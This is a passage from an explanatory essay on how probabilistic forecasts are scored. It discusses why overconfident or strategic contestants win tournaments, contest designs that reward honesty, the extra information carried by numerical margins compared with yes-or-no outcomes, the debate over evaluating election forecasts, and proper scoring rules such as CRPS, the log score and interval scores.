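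The paradox arises because the best contestants give nearly the same probabilities and so get nearly the same score. Less accurate contestants score worse on average, but their scores vary more, and there are many of them. Suppose every true chance is 50%. A perfect forecaster scores exactly 25 in total over 100 questions. A contestant who picks 40% or 60% at random averages 26, with a standard deviation of about 1, and beats the perfect forecaster around 15% of the time. One who picks 30% or 70% averages 29, with a standard deviation of about 2. Among hundreds of contestants, a few will be three standard deviations better than their average, so Aldous expects a winning score of around 23. Even against 20 rivals who pick 40% or 60%, the perfect forecaster goes unbeaten only about 5% of the time.

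It is uncertain how far this applies to real tournaments. The most accurate contestants did much better when Aldous removed the near-perfect forecasters. With typical errors from 15 to 45 points, less accurate contestants were steadily less likely to win, though the winner was still less likely to be among the very best than one might expect. Aldous also treats the contestants' errors as independent, whereas real people who read the same news tend to be wrong in the same direction. The contestants in his main model aren't always overconfident, because half their errors on likely events make their forecasts too cautious. In the simulation, a noisy forecaster can win by luck, whatever the source of the noise.

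There is also evidence that skill lasts. The Good Judgment Project, a research team in a forecasting tournament funded by the US intelligence community, named its top 2% of forecasters "superforecasters" each year. Research that Aldous quotes found that they stayed highly accurate over hundreds of questions, two years in a row. If they had only been lucky, their accuracy should have fallen towards the average. They worked in elite teams, which may have helped them, so their later success wasn't purely a test of how well the first year's scores had identified talent. Still, continued accuracy on new questions by a group chosen over many questions is better evidence of skill than one first-place finish.

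### Prizes for first place

So far, the overconfident forecasters have been sincere, but a prize for first place can also lead people to exaggerate on purpose.

Witkowski and colleagues give an example in which two forecasters compete for a prize on one question. One believes that an event has an 80% chance, and her rival says 90%. If she says 80%, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she says 95%, she wins if it does happen, which she thinks is 80% likely. Exaggerating quadruples her chance of the prize, even though it makes her expected Brier score worse.

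The winner of the 2017 college basketball competition on Kaggle, a site that runs prediction contests, said he had modelled the other contestants' likely entries as well as the games. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize.

*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) describes a simulated contest with ten yes-or-no questions and 35 players, where the aim was to finish in the top five. Ten skilled players answered honestly. Five equally skilled players took the question closest to 50% and changed their answer to 0% or 100% at random. Ten more skilled players made all their answers somewhat more extreme, and the last ten players had little skill. Over 10,000 runs, the players who gambled on one question reached the top five most often, followed by the unskilled players, those who made all their answers more extreme, and finally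 the honest skilled players.

The incentive to distort a forecast weakens as the number of questions grows. Sempere and Lawsen simulated questions about quantities under the Metaculus scoring rule of the time, and found that a perfect forecaster had much less to gain from distorting one answer once there were roughly ten questions. With five questions and 30 rivals, distorting one answer raised the forecaster's chance of a top-three finish from 13.5% to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%.

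Ten questions may not make a contest safe, because that figure applies to questions about quantities, not yes-or-no questions, and to a forecaster who distorts only one answer. In another simulation, with 100 players and 30 questions about quantities, the perfect forecaster reached the top five about 10% of the time, while rivals whose forecasts were centred slightly off the true value did so about 15% of the time.

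Contestants who are far ahead have the opposite incentive, to be too cautious. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) proves that this incentive can persist however many questions there are, contrary to the common belief that honesty is always the best strategy in the long run. In its setting, one forecaster knows the true chances and the rest know nothing and say 50%. If the informed forecaster says 90% each time, they beat the others only if more than 70% of the favoured outcomes happen. Saying 70% instead lowers that threshold to 60%.

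The gain from hedging can be tiny, though. With 32 questions, the informed forecaster would win about 99.9% of the time by honestly saying 90%, so hedging protects them only from a very unlikely defeat. Monroe and colleagues found that two contestants will be roughly honest if both think they could win and neither is sure what the other will say. MacKay hedged this way in the World Cup contest he won. With a few matches left and a narrow lead, he gave more cautious probabilities than he had calculated so that he couldn't lose.

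In a very large contest, every forecaster may exaggerate as much as possible. Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games*, studied contests in which everyone knows the same true chances and wants only to win. With enough contestants, any stable set of fixed strategies has everyone answering 0% or 100% to every question, and the winner is whoever happened to pick the right combination. For one question with a true chance of 70%, four contestants are enough. For ten such independent questions, the proof needs about 169,000 contestants, so it doesn't establish that ordinary tournaments work this way.

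Individual forecasts from such a contest would be useless as probabilities, but their average would be useful. If an event had a 70% chance of happening, about 70% of contestants would call it certain, so the average forecast would be close to 70%. A contestant who forecast 100% might know the exact chance and be playing to win.

Sempere and Lawsen also proved that the formula Good Judgment Open then used was not proper, because it had the flaw that Metaculus avoids on questions that can resolve yes early. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks and no chance after that, but the question stays open for a year. The opening forecast with the best expected score under that formula is 74%. The company behind the site told them it already knew about the problem and that its superforecasters used a platform with a proper rule.

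Forecasters can also improve an average score by choosing their questions. Someone with an average Brier score of 0.16 who wants to keep it low should skip every question whose true chance of a yes is between 20% and 80%, even if they know the chance exactly. A low average may reflect which questions a person answered more than how well they answered them. Sempere and Lawsen suggest requiring everyone to answer every question, or using the crowd's forecast for any question a person skips.

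### Contest rules that reward honesty

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can always make honesty strictly the best policy. Their solution is a lottery, in which better forecasts earn a better chance of the prize. For one question and n contestants, each contestant's chance of winning is

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

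where a score is 1 minus the Brier score. A contestant can't affect the other scores, so the way to maximise the chance of winning is to maximise one's own expected score, and a proper score rewards honesty. In the example with the 80% and 90% beliefs, the first forecaster has a 50.5% chance of winning if she honestly says 80%, and 49.4% if she says 95%.

But the lottery barely favours the better forecaster. With n forecasters, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster among 100 has at most a 2% chance. For contests with many questions, Witkowski and colleagues therefore hold a separate lottery for each question and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the questions are independent, reporting honestly is still the best strategy, and the chance that the most accurate forecaster wins approaches 100% as the number of questions grows.

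The more accurate forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100% slowly as questions are added. The 90% forecaster from the start of this section would win 48% of the lotteries against the 70% forecaster. Over 84 questions, the 70% forecaster would win the prize about 64% of the time, compared with about 98% if the organisers gave it to whoever had the better total score. Because the lotteries add more luck, the expected gap in lotteries won would take about 2,500 questions to reach two standard errors. So the lottery rule, which removes the incentive to exaggerate, also makes it harder to detect people who are overconfident by mistake.

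Researchers have since tried to reduce this drawback. A 2021 design adds a carefully chosen amount of noise to the total scores. With many contestants, it needs far fewer questions than the lotteries, but it gives forecasters an incentive to be only approximately honest. *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* (2025) adapts the lotteries to a series of questions that forecasters answer one at a time. The organiser uses the results so far to decide whose forecasts to rely on, and forecasters do best by being honest even if they plan many questions ahead. According to *WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025), neither the original lotteries nor the 2021 design had ever been used in a meaningful competition, and one important reason was that organisers don't want to pick winners at random.

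Srinivasan and colleagues try to reduce luck without lotteries, by changing what organisers compare forecasts with. Suppose a forecaster gives a 6% chance to an event with a true chance of 5%, and it happens. The usual Brier score penalises this forecast heavily. Under their method, organisers average the forecasts for that event from the contestants who did best on the other questions, and score everyone by their distance from that average. If the average was 4%, the forecaster who said 6% gets an excellent score despite the bad luck.

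They tested the method on a 2023 contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, with 50 yes-or-no questions and 1,683 forecasters, and on 58 questions from a US government research programme. They scored forecasters on between 5 and 40 questions and checked how well each method predicted the same forecasters' Brier scores on ten others. The new scores predicted these better than ordinary Brier scores did in both contests. Because both contests used ordinary rules, the test couldn't show whether the new method would make people more honest.

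The method also assumes that the best forecasters' average is close to the truth. If nearly all of them expect AI to progress faster than it does, a forecaster who shares their mistake will score well, and one who disagrees will score badly even after events show that the disagreement was right. Srinivasan and colleagues assume that questions are independent, and suggest treating groups of related questions separately if they are not. That wouldn't help if the forecasts in every group depended on the same belief about the pace of progress.

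## How much more does the margin reveal than the yes or no?

In a simple model, exposing an overprecise forecaster takes about five times as many questions if we score yes-or-no answers instead of the underlying quantity. If the threshold is at the centre of the forecaster's distribution, scoring yes-or-no answers never exposes the overprecision.

### Two forecasters who differ only in width

In an invented example, two forecasters answer a series of questions, each about the score on a different benchmark. The scores are independent, and each follows a bell curve centred on 60 with a standard deviation of 10. The calibrated forecaster gives that curve, while the overprecise one gives the same centre but a standard deviation of 5.

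Questions about whether the score will be above 60 can't separate them, because both say 50%.

Suppose instead that every question asks whether the score will be above 65. That is half a standard deviation above the centre of the calibrated forecaster's curve and a full standard deviation above the centre of the overprecise forecaster's. The calibrated forecaster gives a probability of 30.9%, which is the true chance, and the overprecise forecaster gives 15.9%.

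| | If yes | If no | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score of the calibrated forecaster | −1.18 | −0.37 | −0.62 |
| Log score of the overprecise forecaster | −1.84 | −0.17 | −0.69 |
| Calibrated forecaster's lead | 0.67 | −0.20 | 0.07 |

The two possible leads are 0.86 apart, so the standard deviation of the lead on one question is 0.86 × √(0.309 × 0.691), or about 0.40. The expected lead reaches two standard errors after

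N = 4 × (standard deviation of the lead)² / (average lead)²

questions, which comes to about 130. With the Brier score it takes about 150.

Scoring the quantity takes account of how far each result fell from 60. The log score for a quantity is the logarithm of the height of the forecaster's curve at the actual result. If a result is z true standard deviations from the centre, the height of the calibrated curve there is proportional to e^(−z²/2)/10, and the height of the overprecise curve is proportional to e^(−2z²)/5. The calibrated forecaster's lead is the difference between the logarithms:

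1.5z² − ln 2

The average of z² is 1, so the average lead is 1.5 − 0.693, or 0.807. The standard deviation of z² is √2, so the standard deviation of the lead is 1.5 × √2, or 2.12. The same formula for N now gives about 28 questions.

Even when organisers score the quantity, the overprecise forecaster does better on about half the questions, because a narrow curve is taller than a wide one within 6.8 points of the centre. The calibrated forecaster's advantage comes from the occasional result that lands far from the centre. After 28 questions, the overprecise forecaster is ahead less than 1% of the time under this scoring, compared with about 19% if organisers score only whether each result was above 65.

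Mild overprecision is harder to detect with either method. If the forecaster states a standard deviation of 8 instead of 5, detecting the overprecision takes about 190 questions if we score the quantity, and about 1,800 if we score only the yes-or-no answer at the threshold of 65.

Medical researchers also lose information when they count how many patients passed a cut-off instead of recording each patient's measurement. *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information* (2026) describes a study of 21,435 randomised trials, two-thirds of which had a yes-or-no outcome. Those trials had more participants on average than the trials with numerical outcomes, yet they had larger standard errors and fewer statistically significant results. This suggests that researchers who give up numerical measurements don't collect enough extra data to make up for the loss, though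 the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using a cut-off, because some yes-or-no outcomes, such as death, have no underlying measurement.

### Where to put the threshold

The figure of 130 questions depends on the threshold being five points from the centre. The next table repeats the calculation for other distances and applies equally to thresholds above and below the centre.

| Distance from centre | True chance of passing | Overprecise forecast | Questions needed, log score | Questions needed, Brier score |
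|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 50% | No number is enough | No number is enough |
| 1 point | 46% | 42% | 2,540 | 2,560 |
| 5 points | 31% | 16% | 131 | 152 |
| 10 points | 16% | 2.3% | 70 | 116 |
| 15 points | 6.7% | 0.13% | 101 | 233 |
| 20 points | 2.3% | 0.003% | 240 | 689 |

With the log score, the best threshold is about one true standard deviation from the centre. Even that threshold takes about 70 questions, two and a half times as many as scoring the quantity. Thresholds near the centre work badly because both forecasts are close to 50%, and distant ones do because nearly every question resolves no, so the rare yes that exposes the overprecise forecaster takes a long time to come. Metaculus' 0.1% minimum would raise the 240 questions in the last row to about 360.

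*Scattering Measures and Information Geometry* (Oda, 2026) calculates the same loss for a physics instrument that records only whether a reading is above a cut-off. The paper uses Fisher information, which measures how precisely an unknown number can be estimated from data. For readings that follow a bell curve, a cut-off at the centre keeps 2/π, or about 64%, of the information about where the centre is, and none about how wide the curve is. Moving the centre slightly changes the share of readings above the cut-off, but widening the curve equally on both sides leaves that share at half.

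Oda also gives a formula for cut-offs away from the centre. Dividing it by the information in the full readings gives the share of information about width that survives:

β²φ(β)² / (2Φ(β)(1 − Φ(β)))

β is the threshold's distance from the centre in standard deviations, and φ(β) is the height of the standard bell curve there. The share of information about the width is 7% at half a standard deviation, 22% at one, 30% at one and a half and 26% at two. Over the same distances, the share of information about the centre falls from 58% to 13%. A threshold at the centre is therefore the best place to check whether forecasters expect too much or too little, but the worst place to check whether they are too sure. Oda's formula describes very small errors in the width, so its best threshold is farther from the centre than the one in the table, which is for a forecaster whose width is wrong by a factor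 of two.

Epidemiologists face the same choice when they turn a measurement such as haemoglobin into a diagnosis of anaemia. Kyomuhangi, Abeku and colleagues (*Understanding the effects of dichotomization of continuous outcomes on geostatistical inference*, 2020) simulated disease surveys and found that estimates of how common a condition is became much worse as the cut-off moved away from the average. They also explain that yes-or-no data can't be used to estimate how much individuals vary, because the data depend only on ratios between that variation and the other unknowns.

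Similarly, the overprecise forecaster's 15.9% for "above 65?" could also come from someone who correctly states a standard deviation of 10 but wrongly expects a score of 55. Questions with thresholds only above the centre can't distinguish people who are too sure from people who expect too low a score. A question about 55 would, because the true chance of a score above 55 is 69%, while the overprecise forecaster would say 84% and the pessimist would say 50%.

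A yes-or-no question can test the width of a forecast nearly as well as the numeric result does if it has a threshold on each side. If the question is whether the score will be between 50 and 70, the calibrated forecaster says 68% and the overprecise forecaster says 95%. The expected gap in log score reaches two standard errors after about 30 questions. But the question writer has to know roughly where forecasters centre their beliefs, and those centres will differ from person to person.

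Question writers who want uncertainty will tend to choose a threshold that people think has about a 50% chance of being met, which is the worst choice for detecting overprecision. Mixing thresholds helps only partly. If a third of the thresholds are at the centre, a third are five points away and a third are ten points away, the gap in log score takes about 140 questions to reach two standard errors, and the questions with thresholds at the centre contribute nothing.

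A yes-or-no question set at the centre of a forecast can hide how wide the forecast is, as happened in the 2024 US presidential election. The election forecaster Nate Silver gave each candidate a 50% chance of winning. Two critics wrote that the result "was supposed to be razor thin", and that the forecasters had failed because Donald Trump won every swing state. Andrew Gelman, a statistician who has worked on election forecasts for *The Economist*, replied in *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025) that the forecasts had never predicted a near-tie in the electoral college. He pointed out that Silver had warned that a normal polling error of about three points could give one candidate all seven swing states. The site FiveThirtyEight had published two scenarios, one with 312 electoral votes for Trump and one with 319 for Kamala Harris.

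A forecaster who was certain of a near-tie would also have said 50%. We couldn't distinguish that forecaster from Silver by who won, but we could by the number of electoral votes.

### What a narrow win proves

Suppose someone forecasts a 90% chance that a model will score above 80 on a benchmark, and it scores 80.5. The forecast's Brier score is 0.01, the same as if the model had scored 95. To judge whether the narrow margin is a bad sign, an observer has to know what margin the forecaster expected.

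A bell curve has 90% of its area above a point 1.28 standard deviations below its centre. If the forecaster's standard deviation was 5 points, the forecaster expected a margin of 6.4 points (1.28 × 5) over the threshold, and so a score of about 86.4.

A margin of 0.5 is 5.9 points less than expected, or 1.2 standard deviations. The forecaster's own curve gave a 12% chance to a score of 80.5 or lower, so a single result like this is unremarkable, but it is still weak evidence against the forecaster. A rival who expected exactly 80, with the same standard deviation of 5, would have said 50%. The rival's curve is twice as high at 80.5 as the 90% forecaster's, so the score favours the rival by two to one. Knowing only that the question resolved yes would favour the 90% forecaster by 1.8 to one.

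A score of 79.5, which is 1.4 standard deviations below the forecaster's centre, would have been only slightly worse news, but the Brier score would have been 0.81 instead of 0.01.

Evidence from margins accumulates quickly if the questions are independent. Suppose the forecaster says 90% on ten questions of this kind and wins each by 0.5. The standard error of the average margin is 5/√10, or 1.58, so the average is (6.4 − 0.5)/1.58, or about 3.7, standard errors below the expected 6.4. If the forecaster's curves were right, the chance of an average that low would be about one in ten thousand. The yes-or-no record alone looks excellent and gives no cause for suspicion, because a calibrated forecaster who says 90% ten times will see all ten resolve yes about 35% of the time.

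This calculation depends on the standard deviation of 5, which the forecaster never stated. A 90% probability implies an expected margin of 1.28 standard deviations but doesn't determine how many points that is.

| Assumed standard deviation | Expected margin | Ten wins by 0.5: standard errors below expectation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0.6 points | 0.9 |
| 1 point | 1.3 points | 2.5 |
| 5 points | 6.4 points | 3.7 |
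| 10 points | 12.8 points | 3.9 |

Half a point is a tiny margin for a benchmark score that could easily move by ten points, but a very large one for British GDP growth, where the threshold in the earlier example was 0.6%. A forecaster with a standard deviation of 0.5 expected margins of about 0.6, so wins by half a point are close to what that forecaster expected.

Ten margins all close to 0.5 don't look like ten draws from a curve with a standard deviation of 5, which would be scattered over many points. The results may have been easier to predict than an observer assumed. The forecaster might have known that each score would end up just over the threshold, and 90% might even have been too cautious. Or the forecaster might have expected much higher scores and been wrong by about six points every time, perhaps because of one mistaken belief behind all ten forecasts. The yes-or-no answers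 and the margins together can't show which explanation is right unless the forecaster stated a distribution in advance.

A second threshold on the same question supplies this missing information, at least if the forecaster's beliefs follow a bell curve. Let z₁ and z₂ be the points on the standard bell curve that correspond to the forecaster's probabilities for thresholds K₁ and K₂. The implied standard deviation is

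σ = (K₂ − K₁)/(z₁ − z₂)

For example, a forecaster might give a 90% chance to a score above 80 and a 10% chance to a score above 90. Under a normal distribution, these probabilities correspond to z-values of 1.28 and −1.28, which imply a mean of 85 and a standard deviation of 10/2.56, or 3.9. The expected margin over 80 is therefore 5 points. If there is only one threshold, an observer can estimate the spread from how far similar forecasts have missed in the past, but that tests whether the forecaster did as well as past errors would suggest, not what the forecaster believed.

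Election forecasters do publish a forecast of the margin, because they usually forecast the vote and calculate the chance of winning from it. *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* (Gelman, Hullman and colleagues, 2020) gives a simplified example from that year's campaign. Joe Biden's predicted share of the two-party vote was 54%, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and he needed about 51.7% to win the electoral college. His chance of winning was Φ((54 − 51.7)/2), or 87.5%, and his expected margin over that threshold was 2.3 points. If the standard deviation were 3 points, his chance would fall to about 78%. If it stayed at 2 points but his predicted share were 53.5%, his chance would fall to about 82%. Someone who saw only the win probability fall couldn't tell whether the forecaster had become less sure of Biden's vote share or had lowered it.

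### The dispute over election forecasts

The closest real test of these ideas comes from a dispute among political scientists and statisticians over whether anyone can tell if presidential election forecasts are good. *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* (Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, 2024) compares a skilled forecaster with a pundit who picks winners by flipping a coin. It calculates how many elections it would take for the skilled forecaster to have a 95% chance of having called more winners correctly than the pundit.

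| Share of winners the forecaster calls correctly | Elections needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 24 |
| 85% | 12 | 48 |
| 75% | 24 | 96 |
| 65% | 65 | 260 |
| 55% | 559 | 2,236 |

The 75% row is based on FiveThirtyEight's record of being right in three of the four previous elections. After one election, a forecaster that skilled leads the coin-flipper 37.5% of the time, trails 12.5% of the time and is otherwise tied. Grimmer and colleagues deliberately chose assumptions that make it easier to tell forecasters apart, including constant skill and independent elections.

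They also compared probabilities instead of yes-or-no calls. If the true chance of a candidate winning was always 89%, a forecaster who said 89% would need seven elections to be reliably ahead of someone who said 50%, but about 650 elections, or 2,588 years, to be reliably ahead of someone who said 85%.

Gelman (2024), in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?*, accepts the mathematics but objects to treating each election as a win or a loss, because forecasters predict the vote margin and some elections are far more informative than others. He notes that a good model could predict Ronald Reagan winning about 60% of the two-party vote in 1984, an election nobody would sensibly have called 50-50.

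Suppose one forecaster predicts that a candidate will win 60% of the vote, another predicts 50%, both forecasts have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the candidate wins 60%. That result is about 260 times as likely under the first forecast as under the second. If an observer records only who won, the same election can favour a forecaster over a coin-flipper by at most two to one. In a close election, the margin adds almost nothing. If the forecasts are 51% and 50% and the result is 51%, it favours the better forecast by only 1.06 to one. Gelman accepts this limit, saying that coin flips weren't so bad in 2000, 2004, 2012, 2016 and 2020, when the elections were close.

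In 2020, Gelman and colleagues made a related point about building forecasts. A model trained only on who won learns almost nothing from landslides such as 1964, 1972 and 1984, because they are easy to call. Correctly calling a virtual tie, such as 1960 or 2000, shows no more skill than calling a coin flip. A model that predicts vote share can learn from every election.

Grimmer and colleagues replied to Gelman that forecasts from 30 or 40 years ago look reasonable in retrospect, but that more elections are needed to distinguish them from other plausible forecasts. They gave the example of Steven Rosenstone, a political scientist who published an early forecasting model in 1983. If his method called 85% of winners correctly and he had started in 1980, it would take until 2028 to tell him apart from a coin-flipper, and longer to tell him apart from a pundit who recognised the obvious cases.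 Their calculation still uses only the winners, so it doesn't answer the objection. Gelman responded that the evidence for Rosenstone's model was how closely it predicted the margins, not whether it called 85% of winners.

Grimmer and colleagues made a better argument in their closing response. They agreed that we can learn something about politics from the relationship between these models and the vote share, but said this doesn't justify the models' probabilities. A forecaster can predict vote shares accurately on average and still be wrong about how uncertain those predictions are.

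Elliott Morris, who ran FiveThirtyEight's forecasts, also responded to Gelman's request for comments, asking for a method that grades forecasters by how far their forecasts are from the actual vote share. He expected this to separate them from random guessers much sooner, perhaps almost immediately. He also suggested a stronger baseline than a coin-flipper, such as a pundit who assumes that each state will vote roughly as it did last time. *How time and pollster history affect U.S. election forecasts* (2024) already measures the gap between forecast and actual margins, alongside the share of races called correctly and the Brier score, and treats the margin as more informative than the share called correctly.

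Nobody in the exchange tested how well grading by vote share separates a skilled forecaster from a coin-flipper. Grimmer and colleagues did compare two kinds of forecast from 2008 to 2020. Forecasts based on polls missed the two-party vote share by an average of 0.9 points, and forecasts based on conditions such as economic growth missed by 1.0. Four elections are too few to rank two reasonable methods this close in accuracy, even when they are graded by vote share.

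### Why electoral votes can be a slower test than state Brier scores

A simulation in the same paper complicates the case for numbers over yes-or-no answers. Grimmer and colleagues treated FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth and drew simulated elections from it, keeping the model's tendency for states to swing together. They counted how many elections it would take to show that four rival forecasts were worse than that model. The results don't show how good the rivals really were, because the simulation assumes that FiveThirtyEight was right.

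| Rival forecast | Electoral votes, absolute error | Electoral votes, squared error | State Brier score | States called correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Cycle | 653 | 529 | 17 | 55 |
| The Economist | Over 1,000 | 302 | 21 | 317 |
| PredictIt | 44 | 33 | 22 | 23 |
| FiveThirtyEight's 2016 forecast | 39 | 29 | 14 | 27 |

In all four comparisons, it took more elections to tell the forecasts apart by their error in the number of electoral votes than by their Brier score on yes-or-no questions about which candidate would win each state. For The Cycle, it took 529 or 653 elections using the electoral vote error and 17 using the Brier score.

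One reason is that the electoral-vote test grades a single predicted total, and totals vary a great deal from one simulated election to the next. Suppose the best possible prediction is μ, a rival predicts a total that differs from it by δ, and the actual total has a standard deviation of σ. The rival's squared error is worse by δ² on average, but the gap on any one election has a standard deviation of 2δσ. It reaches two standard errors after

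N = 16σ²/δ²

elections. The rule for yes-or-no questions in the previous section is a special case, with p(1 − p) in place of σ². If the rule holds here, the 529 elections for The Cycle imply that its predicted total was only about a sixth of a standard deviation from the best one. The Cycle could have been wrong about many individual states and still have arrived at nearly the right total.

Errors in different states can cancel in the expected electoral vote total. If two states with ten electoral votes each are true toss-ups, and a forecaster gives a candidate 60% in one and 40% in the other, the expected total is exactly right. But each error adds 0.01 on average to that state's Brier score. State Brier scores also use more than 50 results per election instead of one, though these are worth far fewer than 50 independent tests because states tend to swing together.

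Counting the states called correctly discards most of this extra information, because two forecasts on the same side of 50% get the same credit. That is probably why separating *The Economist*'s forecast took 317 elections with this count but only 21 with the state Brier score.

Electoral votes are also a poor stand-in for the vote margin that Gelman and Morris wanted to use. Almost every state gives all its electoral votes to whoever finishes first, so a candidate who wins a state by half a point gets the same number as one who wins it by ten. Because the total adds up these yes-or-no results, the simulation doesn't show that vote share would be a slow test.

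These results show that a number isn't automatically more informative than a set of probabilities. Gelman cites them as clear support for the view, which he shares with Grimmer and colleagues, that accuracy alone can't rank reasonable forecasts.

Taken literally, Morris's proposal has the same weakness as the electoral-vote test, because it measures only how far the result is from the centre of the forecast. In the benchmark example, the calibrated and overprecise forecasters both expected 60, so they would always be the same distance from the result, and we couldn't tell them apart however many questions we asked. The 28-question figure came from scoring the whole curve, which penalises a large miss more heavily when the forecaster claimed to be sure.

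## How are forecasts of quantities scored?

A rule for scoring a whole curve combines the stated distribution and the actual outcome into a single score. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures how far the distribution lies from the outcome. The log score uses only the height of the curve at the outcome. Organisers who collect only a range or a few points of the distribution can use the interval score or the pinball score. All of these rules are proper.

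In the SWE-bench Verified example, the narrow forecaster expected 88 with a standard deviation of 3, the wide forecaster expected 80 with a standard deviation of 10, and the best score on the benchmark was 80.9.

### Adding up Brier scores over every threshold

The formula for CRPS is

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

where F(x) is the stated probability that the quantity will be at or below x, and y is the outcome. The term 1{x ≥ y} equals 1 if x is at or above the outcome and 0 otherwise. At any one value of x, the squared bracket is the Brier score for a yes-or-no question with its threshold at x. The integral adds up these scores over every possible threshold, so lower is better. Four of the thresholds give an idea of how this works.

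| Question | Answer | Narrow forecaster | Brier score | Wide forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 75? | Yes | 99.999% | 0.00 | 69% | 0.10 |
| Above 80? | Yes | 99.6% | 0.00 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Above 85? | No | 84% | 0.71 | 31% | 0.10 |
| Above 90? | No | 25% | 0.06 | 16% | 0.03 |
| Total | | | 0.77 | | 0.47 |

The narrow forecaster scores better at 75 and 80 and worse at 85 and 90. Its loss at 85 alone is larger than its two gains combined, so the wide forecaster has the better total score.

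Over all thresholds, the narrow forecaster's CRPS is 5.4 and the wide forecaster's is 2.4, which reverses their ranking on "above 80?". About 3.6 of the 5.4 comes from thresholds between 80.9 and 85, where the narrow forecaster was at least 84% sure of a yes and the answer was no. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, recommend plotting the Brier score at each threshold, because the area under the curve is the CRPS and the plot shows which thresholds added most to it.

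For a bell curve with centre μ and standard deviation σ, Gneiting and Raftery give a formula that avoids the integral. With z = (y − μ)/σ, it is

CRPS = σ [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π]

They also give a version that works for any distribution with a finite average:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here X and X′ are two independent random draws from the forecaster's distribution, and E means the average over many draws. The first term is the average distance between the draws and the outcome, and the second is a credit that grows with the spread of the forecast. The narrow forecaster's draws are on average 7.1 points from the outcome of 80.9, and the wide forecaster's are 8.0 points away. But the narrow forecaster's credit is only 1.7, while the wide forecaster's is 5.6.

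A single-number forecast gets no credit for spread, so its CRPS is its distance from the outcome. A bare forecast of 88 would have scored 7.1 and a bare forecast of 80 would have scored 0.9. The wide forecaster therefore scored 1.5 points worse than a bare forecast of 80, because the centre turned out to be nearly right. Expressing uncertainty is worthwhile only because the centre will be further off on other questions.

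### The height of the curve at the outcome

In symbols, the log score from the previous section is ln f(y), where f(y) is the curve's height at the outcome. For a bell curve it equals

−ln σ − z²/2 − 0.92

so a forecaster loses points for a wide curve and for every standard deviation by which the outcome misses the centre.

| | Width (−ln σ) | Miss (−z²/2) | Constant | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
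| Narrow forecaster | −1.10 | −2.80 | −0.92 | −4.8 |
| Wide forecaster | −2.30 | −0.00 | −0.92 | −3.2 |

The wide forecaster leads by 1.6. Raising e to that power gives 4.9, so the wide forecaster's curve was 4.9 times as high at 80.9. Gneiting and Raftery point out that a difference in log scores is the logarithm of the Bayes factor, the standard measure of how strongly data favour one model over another. The statistician I. J. Good called this logarithm the weight of evidence. CRPS has no such interpretation, but it has the advantage of being in the same units as the benchmark.

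The height of a curve can exceed 1, so this score can be positive, unlike the log score for yes-or-no questions. Forecasters can also exploit it when a quantity takes only certain values. For example, a single run on a benchmark with 100 tasks can produce only whole percentages, so a forecaster could get an enormous score by placing very tall, thin spikes on those numbers. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem appeared in a 2005 forecasting challenge. Organisers can avoid it by scoring the probability of each possible value instead of the height of a curve, or by using a rule such as CRPS.

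### Scoring ranges and quantiles

A quantile is a value that the forecaster thinks the outcome has a given chance of falling below. The narrow forecaster's 10% quantile is 84.2, and the wide forecaster's is 67.2. If the forecaster states q as the quantile at level τ, the pinball score is

τ(y − q) if the outcome y is at or above q

(1 − τ)(q − y) if it is below q

Lower scores are better. For a 10% quantile, each point by which the outcome falls below the forecast q adds nine times as much to the score as each point by which it exceeds q. The outcome is 3.3 points below the narrow forecaster's q, for a score of 0.9 × 3.3, or 2.9, and 13.7 points above the wide forecaster's q, for a score of 0.1 × 13.7, or 1.4.

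The interval score combines two quantiles into a range. For a range from l to u that is supposed to contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, it is

(u − l) + (2/α)(l − y) if y is below l

(u − l) + (2/α)(y − u) if y is above u

and simply the width, u − l, if the outcome falls inside. For an 80% range, α is 0.2 and each point outside the range costs 10.

| 80% range | Width | Distance outside | Interval score |
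|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow forecaster, 84.2 to 91.8 | 7.7 | 3.3 | 40.2 |
| Wide forecaster, 67.2 to 92.8 | 25.6 | 0 | 25.6 |

The multiplier 2/α makes the score proper. For an 80% range, the multiplier is 10, so lowering the bottom of the range by one point adds 1 to the width and reduces the penalty by 10 if the outcome falls below the range. This improves the expected score only if the chance of such an outcome is more than 10%, so the best place for the bottom is where that chance is exactly 10%.

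A forecasting method can be worse than another even if its ranges contain the outcome just as often and are narrower on average. Gneiting and Raftery simulated 100,000 forecasts of a series whose uncertainty changes from one step to the next, and compared three methods of setting 95% ranges. All three methods' ranges contained the outcome about 95% of the time. The method with the narrowest ranges, with an average width of 3.79, shrank them to a single point exactly when uncertainty was highest. It scored 10.6, which is worse than the 9.6 scored by the correct method, whose ranges had an average width of 4.00.

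Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain how to combine several ranges into a weighted interval score:

WIS = (½|y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × ISₖ) / (K + ½)

where m is the forecaster's median, K is the number of ranges and ISₖ is the interval score of range k. With many evenly spaced ranges, WIS approaches CRPS. In the SWE-bench Verified example, the median and just two ranges, at 50% and 80%, already come close.

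| | From width | From misses | WIS | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow forecaster | 0.7 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| Wide forecaster | 2.4 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

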